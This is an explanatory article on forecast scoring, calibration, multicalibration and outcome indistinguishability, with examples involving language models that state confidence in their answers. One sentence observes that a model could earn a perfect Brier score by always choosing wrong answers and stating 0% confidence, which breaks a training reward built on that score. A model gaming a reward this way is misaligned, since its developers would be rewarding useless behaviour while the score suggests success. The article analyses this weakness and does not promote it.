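# Proper scoring rules, multicalibration and what calibration guarantees

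## How probability forecasts are scored

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Language models now make forecasts about their own work. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test for such models, the model answers a four-choice question and states, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely its answer is to be right. One outcome is very little evidence of a forecast's quality, because 70% may have been the right number even if the day stays dry. Evaluators therefore assess many forecasts together, using calibration and scoring rules. Calibration is a property of the whole set of forecasts. A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known, and the evaluator averages the numbers.

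A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability v they use, a fraction v of the cases given that probability turn out positive. For example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition as E[y | p(x) = v] = v, where x is whatever the forecaster knows about the case, p(x) is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Because the condition groups cases only by the stated probability, a forecaster who knows only the base rate, the share of positive outcomes in the whole population, and always states it is perfectly calibrated.

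Scoring rules come from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) was worried about forecasters at the US Weather Bureau who found it easier to work out what would score well than to analyse the weather, and who ended up "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting what they thought. I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic score in 1952, and Winkler and Murphy introduced the word "proper" for scores like these in 1968. In 1973, Allan Murphy split Brier's score into parts with separate meanings. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) made the general theory rigorous in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, though most later work cites the 2007 journal version.

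### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", which gives exactly double the modern figure and a scale from 0 to 2.)

A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability it believes, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. To see that the Brier score passes, suppose that the event has probability p and the forecaster says q. With probability p the event happens and the cost is (1−q)². With probability 1−p it does not, and the cost is q². The expected score is

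p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)²

where the last step adds and subtracts p². The forecaster has no influence over p(1−p). The other term is zero when q = p and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the unique best one and the score is strictly proper.

The p in this proof can be read as the forecaster's belief or as the actual frequency of the event. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call it misleading to speak of the "true probability", because the p that matters for incentives is the forecaster's own belief, and two forecasters may hold different beliefs about the same event. On that reading, a proper score rewards forecasters for reporting their beliefs honestly but does not ensure that those beliefs are accurate. If p is instead the actual frequency, the same formula gives the amount by which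 an error in the forecast probability worsens the average score. An error of 0.2 worsens it by 0.04, and an error of 0.05 by only 0.0025.

A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts only on average. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 but reports 1 will score better than an honest colleague on the 70% of days when the event happens. Larger losses on the other 30% more than cancel these gains, but only over a long enough run.

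Absolute error is not a proper score, though it looks as natural as squared error. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected absolute error is p(1−q) + (1−p)q = p + q(1−2p). This is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at 0 or 1. A forecaster does best to report 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. Jolliffe and Stephenson use absolute error as their example of a score under which hedging always improves the expected result (except when p is exactly one half, where every report does equally well).

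The logarithmic score gives a forecast of q a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1−q) if it does not. It is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty for one forecast is at most 1. A wrong forecast of 99% gets a logarithmic penalty of 4.6, and one of 99.9% gets 6.9. A wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty, which makes the forecaster's average infinite no matter how many good forecasts it includes. The table gives the expected penalty for four possible reports when the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7.

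| Stated probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Replacing absolute error, which is linear, with an error function that curves upward is not enough to make honest forecasts score best. With the fourth power of the error, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.57, which understates its confidence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives the exact condition under which honesty is optimal for scores that depend only on the size t of the gap between forecast and outcome: the slope of the error function divided by t must be symmetric about t = ½. Squared error meets this condition because the ratio is constant, but for the fourth power the ratio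 is 4t², which is not symmetric.

Counting correct predictions, the most common way to grade a classifier, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 maximizes their expected score by reporting 0.7, but reporting 0.51 or 1 would earn the same score, because all three forecasts make rain more likely than not. The forecaster therefore has no incentive to report 0.7 rather than any other probability above 0.5.

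All of these cases come from one construction, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to McCarthy and to Savage. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. The construction starts with any strictly convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1, where G(p) is the expected reward of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. If the forecaster reports q instead, the expected reward is the height at p of the line tangent to the curve at q. A strictly convex curve lies above each tangent line except where they touch, so reporting p gives the highest expected reward. Every strictly proper score for a yes/no event can be built this way, apart from some technicalities about infinite values. The curve −p(1−p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p) gives the logarithmic score. The gap between the curve and the tangent at p is the expected loss from misreporting,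 which for the Brier score is the (q−p)² in the proof above.

Infinitely many scores are proper, so propriety alone does not select one. Proper scores differ in which errors they penalize most. Suppose someone acts on a forecast whenever the probability exceeds a threshold c, which depends on how bad it would be to act unnecessarily compared with failing to act when needed. Schervish proved in 1989 that a proper score is in effect a weighted average of the losses over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(c(1−c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 100 at c = 0.01. The difference matters a good deal for rare disasters. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 1% for an event with a real chance of one in ten thousand loses on average only about 0.0001 more than one who gives the true probability.

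### Murphy's decomposition

An average Brier score of 0.15 may come from a poor forecaster with an easy job or a good one with a hard job. Murphy's decomposition separates the possibilities:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Suppose there are N cases with base rate b, and that the forecaster uses a limited set of values. It states the value fₖ in nₖ cases, and in those cases the event happens at the rate oₖ. Then:

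- uncertainty = b(1−b)
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)²
- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)²

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is 0.25 when half the outcomes are positive and zero when all of them are the same. Resolution is the spread of the outcome rates around the base rate, and higher is better. It is large if the forecaster gives likely and unlikely cases different probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. Reliability is the part of the score caused by miscalibration. Despite the name, a higher value is worse, and a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero.

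Murphy's own derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, found one that takes a few lines. Take the forecasts as issued, and set beside them two alternatives for the same cases. One is a recalibrated version, which swaps each stated value for the outcome rate observed at that value. The other states the base rate every time. Writing B for the Brier score, it is trivially true that

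B(issued) = B(base rate) − [B(base rate) − B(recalibrated)] + [B(issued) − B(recalibrated)]

and the three parts turn out to equal Murphy's three terms. Reliability is thus the improvement that recalibration would bring on these cases, and resolution is the lead that the recalibrated forecasts would then have over the bare base rate. Neither can be negative, since within each group of cases the observed rate is the constant with the lowest squared error.

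Every proper score, not just squared error, splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability, a result that Siegert credits Bröcker with proving. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the same form for forecasts over any finite number of outcomes.

If nearly every forecast is a different number, evaluators have to sort forecasts into bins. The three terms then no longer add up exactly, because the forecasts vary inside each bin, but the gap is usually small. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a study of reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), used ten bins and found a gap of 0.003 to 0.006 for the confidence that the models stated in words. The decomposition also showed that this stated confidence had worse reliability (a higher term) and worse resolution (a lower term) than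 a probe that estimated confidence from the models' internal states.

When a model estimates the probability that its own answers are right, the base rate in the uncertainty term is the model's accuracy, so it differs between models. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.0475, even though its forecasts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right half the time would need a resolution of at least 0.2025, out of a possible 0.25, to match that score. Most of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from their accuracy. A model could even get a perfect score of zero by always choosing wrong answers and stating a 0% probability that each is right, which is a problem if the score is used as a training reward.

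### Three forecasters

Suppose half of all cases have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The base rate is then 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.25. One forecaster cannot tell the cases apart and always says 0.5. A second can tell them apart and says 0.9 or 0.1. A third can tell them apart just as well but is overconfident and says 1 or 0.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
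|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but comes last by a wide margin. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use the same numbers and describe the 0.16 it loses as a grouping term, the penalty for giving unlike cases the same probability. The overconfident forecaster is miscalibrated at every value it states but loses only 0.01 for it. Its more extreme forecasts gain it nothing, because its resolution is the same as that of the forecaster who says 0.9 or 0.1.

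A good score and good calibration are different things, and people who work with both still confuse them. *ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score and describes lower values as better calibration. But its own baseline, a model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence, is perfectly calibrated and has an expected score of 0.1875. A model that always reports 100% and is right nine times in ten is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.10. Prati and Johari correctly describe proper scores as measuring calibration and resolution together. Brier had already warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies was not enough to show how useful the forecasts were.

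The penalty for overconfidence depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the constant forecaster has an average loss of 0.693, and the one who says 0.9 or 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325. The one who says 1 or 0 has an infinite loss and ranks last. Only a nearly certain forecaster would do worse than the constant one, since even forecasts of 0.999 and 0.001 would have given a slightly lower average loss of 0.692.

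The Brier score is not a measure of calibration, but grading forecasters on calibration alone gives up propriety. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome rate at that probability. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which people's true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows and states all of these probabilities will almost never use the same number twice, so each number is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and the gap is at least 1/3 every time. An uninformed forecaster who says 0.5 for everyone does better in a large sample, because the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

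Hartline and colleagues constructed a calibration measure without this flaw for the case where all forecasts are made before any outcome is known. Forecasters have more room to game the measure when outcomes arrive one at a time. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) repeats a known example in which a run of fair coin flips is followed by a run of certain zeros, then a run of certain ones. If the coin flips give too many ones, the forecaster can keep saying 0.5 during the certain zeros until exactly half of the outcomes it forecast at 0.5 are ones. It then finishes with an ECE of exactly zero by stating probabilities it knows to be false. Gokul and colleagues proved that no measure for this setting can rule out such gains entirely and still separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, but they also built measures that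 make the gain vanishingly small.

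## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves open

Calibration is most useful to people who have to act on a forecast and know nothing else about the case. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where the loss is 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 for going without it on a rainy day. If the chance of rain is v, the expected loss is 0.1(1−v) with the umbrella and 0.9v without it, so carrying it is better when v is above 0.1.

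This calculation uses the real chance of rain, but the rule still holds for a calibrated forecast, which may be far from the real chance on any particular day. On days with a forecast of 0.3, it rains 30% of the time, so carrying the umbrella gives an average loss of 0.07 and leaving it gives 0.27, just as if each of those days had a 30% chance of rain. Someone who has only the forecast cannot tell these days apart and has to treat them alike. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast value, so no remapping of the forecasts would lower the person's average loss. Gopalan and Hu prove this for every decision problem, however many actions it offers. They also prove the converse, that if taking the forecasts at face value is the best policy in every decision problem, the forecasts are calibrated.

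The average loss then equals the loss that the forecast implies, which may be much higher than the loss under the best possible forecast. Suppose that half of all days have no chance of rain and the other half have a 40% chance. A forecaster who always says 0.2 is calibrated. Someone who trusts this forecaster carries an umbrella every day and loses an average of 0.08 a day, as expected. If the forecaster instead said 0 on the dry days and 0.4 on the others, the same person would leave the umbrella at home half the time and lose only 0.03 a day. A miscalibrated forecaster who always says 0.05 is worse than either, because the person never carries the umbrella and expects to lose 0.045 a day but actually loses 0.18.

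The guarantee does not extend to users with knowledge of their own, whom a later section covers. It also holds only on average over the whole population, so forecasts that are calibrated over the year may be miscalibrated in September. Multicalibration addresses this problem.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can stay calibrated by always stating the base rate, but this requires knowing that rate. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even the base rate. In their setting, the forecaster makes one forecast a day and sees each outcome before making the next. An adversary who knows the forecaster's method chooses the weather and tries to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

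A forecaster with a deterministic method loses this game. The adversary can work out today's forecast from the history and make it rain exactly when that forecast is below 0.5. It rains on every day with a forecast of 0.4 and on no day with a forecast of 0.6. The gap between the forecast and the outcome rate is 0.6 in both cases, and at least 0.5 for every possible forecast.

Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, credit Oakes and Dawid with proving in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster can avoid this.

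Randomising helps because the adversary has to choose the weather before seeing the day's forecast. If the forecaster tosses a coin between 0.49 and 0.51, the adversary cannot make it rain only on the 0.49 days. In Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a look back at the result, the proof treats forecasting as a game in which one side's loss is the other's gain:

1. The forecaster may use only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, over a fixed number of days, so both sides have finitely many strategies.
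2. Suppose the adversary had to announce a strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over enough days, the outcome rate at each frequently used value would very probably be within about 1/k of that value.
3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who can do this well against every announced strategy also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them, unannounced.

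Given enough days, the forecaster can therefore come as close to calibration as they like, whatever the weather does and without any knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Vohra's original bound on the total calibration error over T days grows like T^(2/3), which means an average gap of roughly 0.01 after a million days, ignoring constants. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, lowered the exponent to about 0.663.

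A harder test can expose some ignorant forecasters, but no test of the kind described below can reliably expose them all. Suppose two rainy days always alternate with two dry ones. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, even on the odd-numbered and even-numbered days taken separately, but it fails a check on the days that follow two dry ones, since it rains on all of them. Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper presents a theorem of Sandroni's that rules out a general solution. Take any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and would very probably pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing can use some randomised method to pass it with at least the same guaranteed probability. Keeping the test secret does not help, because the forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones, and the theorem covers mixtures too.

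These methods need feedback after every forecast, so they don't work when someone must forecast a whole batch of cases at once. Even then, stating a known base rate for every case gives good calibration. Good calibration is therefore only weak evidence of expertise. Bad calibration can be strong evidence that a forecaster lacks it. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened only 15% of the time.

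### Grouping loss

A forecaster may be able to tell some cases apart and not others. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado measure what this costs by splitting the expected score into three parts. For the Brier score, the identity is

Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

Here S is the stated probability, C is the outcome rate among all cases with that stated probability, and Q is the true probability given everything on record about the case. The first term is Murphy's reliability. The second is the grouping loss, the error from giving the same stated probability to cases with different true probabilities. The third is the uncertainty that would remain even if a forecaster used the record perfectly. The last two terms add up to Murphy's uncertainty minus resolution, so on a given set of cases, any gain in resolution reduces the grouping loss by the same amount.

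Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. Everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. High accuracy does not rule out this kind of error either. If a score of 0.7 covers some cases with a true probability of 0.55 and others with 0.85, "yes" is the best yes/no prediction for all of them, but a doctor who treats only patients with scores above 0.8 will leave the cases at 0.85 untreated.

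Recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss because its only input is the score, so two cases with the same score before the remapping have the same score after it. The best possible remapping removes only the calibration loss, and a remapping that merges different scores can increase the grouping loss. Reducing the grouping loss requires information about the cases that is missing from the score.

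*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limit of calibration with a language model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. All of its wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. Remapping 0.9 to 0.8 makes the confidence perfectly calibrated but lowers the Brier score only from 0.17 to 0.16. If the record identifies the questions that cause the confusion, all of the remaining 0.16 is grouping loss. A reviewer who knew about the pattern could catch every error, but the recalibrated confidence wouldn't help find them because it is 0.8 for every answer.

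Grouping loss is harder to measure than miscalibration because nobody observes Q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues get a lower bound by dividing cases with the same score into regions and comparing the regions' outcome rates. If cases with a score of 0.7 fall into two equal regions with rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.01 on the Brier scale. Differences in Q within each region would add to the loss. They found grouping loss this way in pre-trained vision and language models, notably on data unlike the training data.

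Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that combining forecasts can also undo calibration. Suppose half the outcomes are positive, and one forecaster always knows the outcome and predicts 0 or 1, while another predicts 0.5 every time. Both are calibrated, but their average is 0.25 whenever the outcome is negative and 0.75 whenever it is positive.

### Calibration and equal error rates

Calibration became part of a public dispute over the fairness of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Critics of that analysis replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

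Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can almost never satisfy both sides. They asked for calibration within each group, and also for the same average score in both groups among people who turn out positive, and likewise among people who turn out negative. Call these two averages x and y. In a group with base rate b, calibration makes the average score equal to b, so

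bx + (1 − b)y = b, and therefore y/(1 − x) = b/(1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, b must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for scores with a cut-off, above which a person counts as high risk:

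false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the PPV and the false negative rate were equal across the groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

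However, equal PPV at a cut-off is a different condition from calibration. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) notes that some specially constructed scores are calibrated in each group and still have equal error rates. For example, suppose half of the first group score 0.8 and half score 0.2, while 32% of the second group score 0.5 and the rest score about 0.06. With a cut-off of 0.4, both groups have a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 20%, although their base rates are 50% and 20%. The PPV is 80% in the first group and 50% in the second.

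Unequal error rates don't necessarily indicate unfairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine year-ahead forecasts of rain for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast is 0.8 every day in city A and 0.2 every day in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are calibrated in both cities. But the error on dry days is larger in A, because the forecast was 0.8 there and 0.2 in B, and the mayor of A complains that pessimistic forecasts for sunny days drove tourists away. The reply is that nobody could have known in advance which days in A would be dry, and that rain really was more likely there.

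The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a related argument with people who carry coins of known bias. An algorithm that predicts heads from the bias alone looks fair but violates most statistical criteria of fairness. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics of Hedden respond that his argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that the criteria may still be necessary for some of those systems. Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates have real consequences. If high-risk defendants get longer sentences, people who would not have reoffended serve more time on average in the group with the higher false positive rate.

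Forecasts can be calibrated for a group and still harm some of its members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group that group's average probability of repayment. The forecasts would be calibrated for the group, but its creditworthy members would be denied loans. This is another case of grouping loss, but unlike the mayor's complaint, it concerns people the lender could have identified in advance.

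### Measuring miscalibration

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so the guarantees above matter in practice only if evaluators can measure how far off the forecasts are. The usual measure, ECE, can change abruptly when the forecasts barely change. If two cases have outcomes 1 and 0 and both are forecast at 0.5, ECE is zero because the outcome rate matches the forecast. If the first forecast drops to 0.499 and the second rises to 0.501, each case is alone at its forecast value, with a gap of 0.501, so ECE jumps to 0.501. Moving each forecast the same distance towards its outcome instead would raise ECE almost as much, to 0.499.

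Sorting forecasts into bins does not solve the problem. If the number of equal-width bins is odd, 0.499 and 0.501 both fall in the middle bin and the error is close to zero, but if it is even, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the error is again about one half. Binning also lets errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin, which biases the estimate of miscalibration downwards.

The smooth calibration error removes the jump. Gopalan and Hu show that ECE is the maximum average of w(p)(y − p), where the weight w(p) can be any function of the forecast p with values between −1 and 1. In the example, a weight of 1 at 0.499 and −1 at 0.501 gives this maximum. The smooth calibration error uses the same formula but allows only weights that change no faster than the forecast does. The two weights can then differ by at most 0.002, and the error is about 0.0005. Evaluators can also estimate it from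 far fewer cases than ECE may need.

It is closely related to the distance to calibration, the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In the example this distance is 0.001, since moving both forecasts back to 0.5 is enough. Forecasts and outcomes alone do not determine the distance exactly, because it also depends on which cases share a forecast. The smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with the forecasts and outcomes, and the largest such distance is at most four times the square root of the smallest.

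This robustness weakens the decision guarantee. Someone who bets on a positive outcome whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 would lose both bets after the nudge in the wrong direction, but would win both by reversing the forecasts. The calibration decision loss is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by remapping the forecasts instead of trusting them. Gopalan and Hu report that it always lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE, so with an ECE of 0.05 it could be as low as about 0.0025 or as high as 0.1. It is 0.1 if every forecast is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.55, because a bettor at even odds then always picks the wrong side. It is close to the minimum if the forecasts are spread evenly and each is 0.05 too high, because only those near a decision threshold lead to a wrong choice.

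| Measure | Both forecasts at 0.5 | After the wrong nudge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.501 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Distance to calibration | 0 | 0.001 |
| Calibration decision loss | 0 | 1 |

A small smooth calibration error still protects people whose choices change gradually with the forecast, or who add some randomness to their choices. The bound is weaker, though, since an error of ε only limits their loss to order √ε.

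The choice of measure also affects what a forecaster can achieve against an adversary. Ji and Gu proved that the best achievable total smooth calibration error over T days grows like √T, more slowly than is possible for ECE, and the same rate holds for the distance to calibration. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a method that achieves this rate for the distance without randomising. Its total distance never exceeds 2√T + 1, which is at most about 0.02 a day over 10,000 days. The adversary who makes it rain only when the forecast is below 0.5 can still keep such a forecaster's ECE at one half or more, and anyone who bets on rain only when the forecast is at least 0.5 will lose every bet.

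## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Suppose a hospital uses a calibrated risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, points out that the score may still be too high for older patients and too low for patients from one clinic. Recalibrating each group separately fails when groups overlap, because an older patient from that clinic would get two different scores.

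Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration for this problem. A predictor is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a tolerance α, in every group. For each group S and each prediction v, the members of S who receive v must have an average true probability within α of v, unless they make up only a small part of S. The groups may overlap, and they need not involve race, sex or any other sensitive attribute. A natural collection contains every group that a short rule can pick out from the record, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

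Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find some people who did better than predicted. They may have been lucky, or the learner may have overlooked something. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the learner responsible only if a rule in the collection could have picked these people out beforehand. No rule could have picked out the dry days in city A, so the mayor can't fault the learner for its predictions on those days.

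Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that requires the average prediction in each group to match that group's average outcome. An example with four equal cells shows how much each condition can miss. The letters stand for two clinics and the numbers for two age bands.

| Cell | True rate | Constant predictor | Reversed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
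| B1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The true rate is 0.5 in both clinics and both age bands, so the constant predictor is multicalibrated for these four groups, although it is wrong by 0.3 in every cell. The reversed predictor also averages 0.5 in each group, so it is multiaccurate. But 80% of the patients to whom it gives 0.2 have the event, so ordinary calibration is enough to rule it out. Its Brier score is 0.52, against 0.25 for the constant predictor. Multicalibration rules out the constant predictor only if the collection includes finer groups.

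### Correcting one group at a time

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is a loop:

1. Start with any predictor, such as 0.5 for everyone.
2. Look for a group and a value v where the outcome rate among members with prediction v differs from v by more than the tolerance.
3. Change those predictions to the observed rate and go back to step 2. If the search finds nothing, stop.

The loop ends even though correcting one group can upset the calibration of another that overlaps it, because every correction lowers the Brier score. By the formula that proved the score proper, moving a prediction from v to the observed rate m lowers the average squared error of those cases by (v−m)². A correction of size δ on a share μ of all cases therefore lowers the Brier score by μδ², and the score cannot fall below zero. If every correction is at least 0.1 and covers at least 1% of cases, each one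 lowers the score by at least 0.0001, so a predictor that starts with a score of 0.25 needs at most 2,500 corrections.

Suppose the collection in the example includes the four cells. Each correction moves the predictions for a quarter of the cases by 0.3 and lowers the score by 0.0225. After four corrections, the score has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16, the best possible, and no grouping loss remains.

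Adding only A1 to the original four groups would have been enough. Once the loop moves the predictions for A1 patients to 0.8, the only patients in clinic A still at 0.5 are those in A2, whose rate is 0.2. The loop corrects them, then corrects B1 in the same way through age band 1, and finally B2 through clinic B.

In practice the learner has to estimate the rates from a sample, and each correction determines which groups and values it checks next. Reusing the same sample for these checks can cause overfitting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any single case can affect the estimates. The finished predictor is a chain of corrections, so it is only moderately more complex than the rules that define the groups, however complicated the process that produces the outcomes is.

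The loop can also start from an existing model. Fairness conditions often reduce accuracy, but multicalibration reduces it very little if the tolerance α is small. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the final squared error exceeds the original model's by less than 6α, and that any large change to the predictions is an improvement. Even with α = 0.01, the bound allows the error to increase by almost 0.06, which is large next to a Brier score of 0.16.

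Step 2 takes the most computation. With 100 yes/no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by a combination of four. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to the number of groups. A faster search has to solve a problem called weak agnostic learning. The input is a set of cases with numerical labels, here the gaps between outcomes and predictions. If membership of some group in the collection correlates with the labels, the learner must find a rule that also correlates with them, perhaps less strongly. "Agnostic" means that the method doesn't rely on any assumption about where the labels come from.

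Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration and weak agnostic learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, so a fast method for either gives a fast method for the other. Agnostic learning is hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, multicalibration's running time for some collections of groups must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of groups.

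### Outcome indistinguishability

A patient either survives for five years or does not, and nobody can repeat the case to check a forecast of 70%. With enough detail on record, no other patient has the same file either. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose a meaning for such a number that does not depend on repetition. They compare real outcomes with simulated ones, which come from tossing a coin for each patient with the predictor's own probability of heads. A test looks at a patient and an outcome and either accepts or rejects. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test in the class,

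|Pr[test accepts a real outcome] − Pr[test accepts a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε

Dwork and colleagues illustrate four versions of the definition with the example of a medical board that audits a survival predictor. In each version, the board sees patients' files and outcomes and tries to tell whether the outcomes are real.

| Level | What else the board may use | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multiaccuracy |
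| Sample access | The prediction for each patient in the sample | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any patient it asks about | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Code access | The program itself | Stronger still |

To check the first match, consider the test that accepts when the patient belongs to group S and the outcome is positive. It accepts real outcomes with probability Pr[S] times the outcome rate in S, and simulated ones with probability Pr[S] times the average prediction in S. The difference is the multiaccuracy error in S times Pr[S]. For the constant predictor in the example, the test for A1 accepts 20% of real cases and 12.5% of simulated ones, while the test for clinic A accepts 25% of both.

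A board with sample access can also use the prediction in its test. For the reversed predictor, the board can accept whenever the prediction is 0.2 and the outcome is positive, which happens in 40% of real cases and 10% of simulated ones. Gopalan and Hu show that ordinary calibration is also a form of indistinguishability, for tests that use only the prediction and the outcome.

A predictor can pass every feasible test and still be far from the true probabilities. Suppose patients' outcomes are fixed in advance and half are positive, but no feasible computation can guess a patient's outcome from their file with noticeably better than even odds. A prediction of 1/2 for everyone then passes every feasible test, although each patient's true probability is 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues conclude that observation alone cannot recover the exact laws behind the outcomes.

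### Lower bounds and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The correction loop works at all four levels, but the size of the resulting predictor differs enormously. With sample access, the predictor is larger than the tests by a factor of about 1/ε². With oracle access, each test may query the current predictor q times, so each correction builds q copies of the old predictor into the new one. The factor then becomes roughly q to the power 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 and ten queries, ignoring constants, the factors are 100 for sample access and 10¹⁰⁰ for oracle access.

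Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some such blow-up is unavoidable. In their construction, the real outcomes are answers to a sequence of computational problems, each harder than the last. The first test checks answers to the easiest problem directly. The second test is too fast to solve the next problem, but it can check the predictor's answer by breaking the problem into several easier ones and querying the predictor for their answers. Each later test checks a harder problem in the same way, so a predictor that passes all these fast tests must be able to solve the hardest problem.

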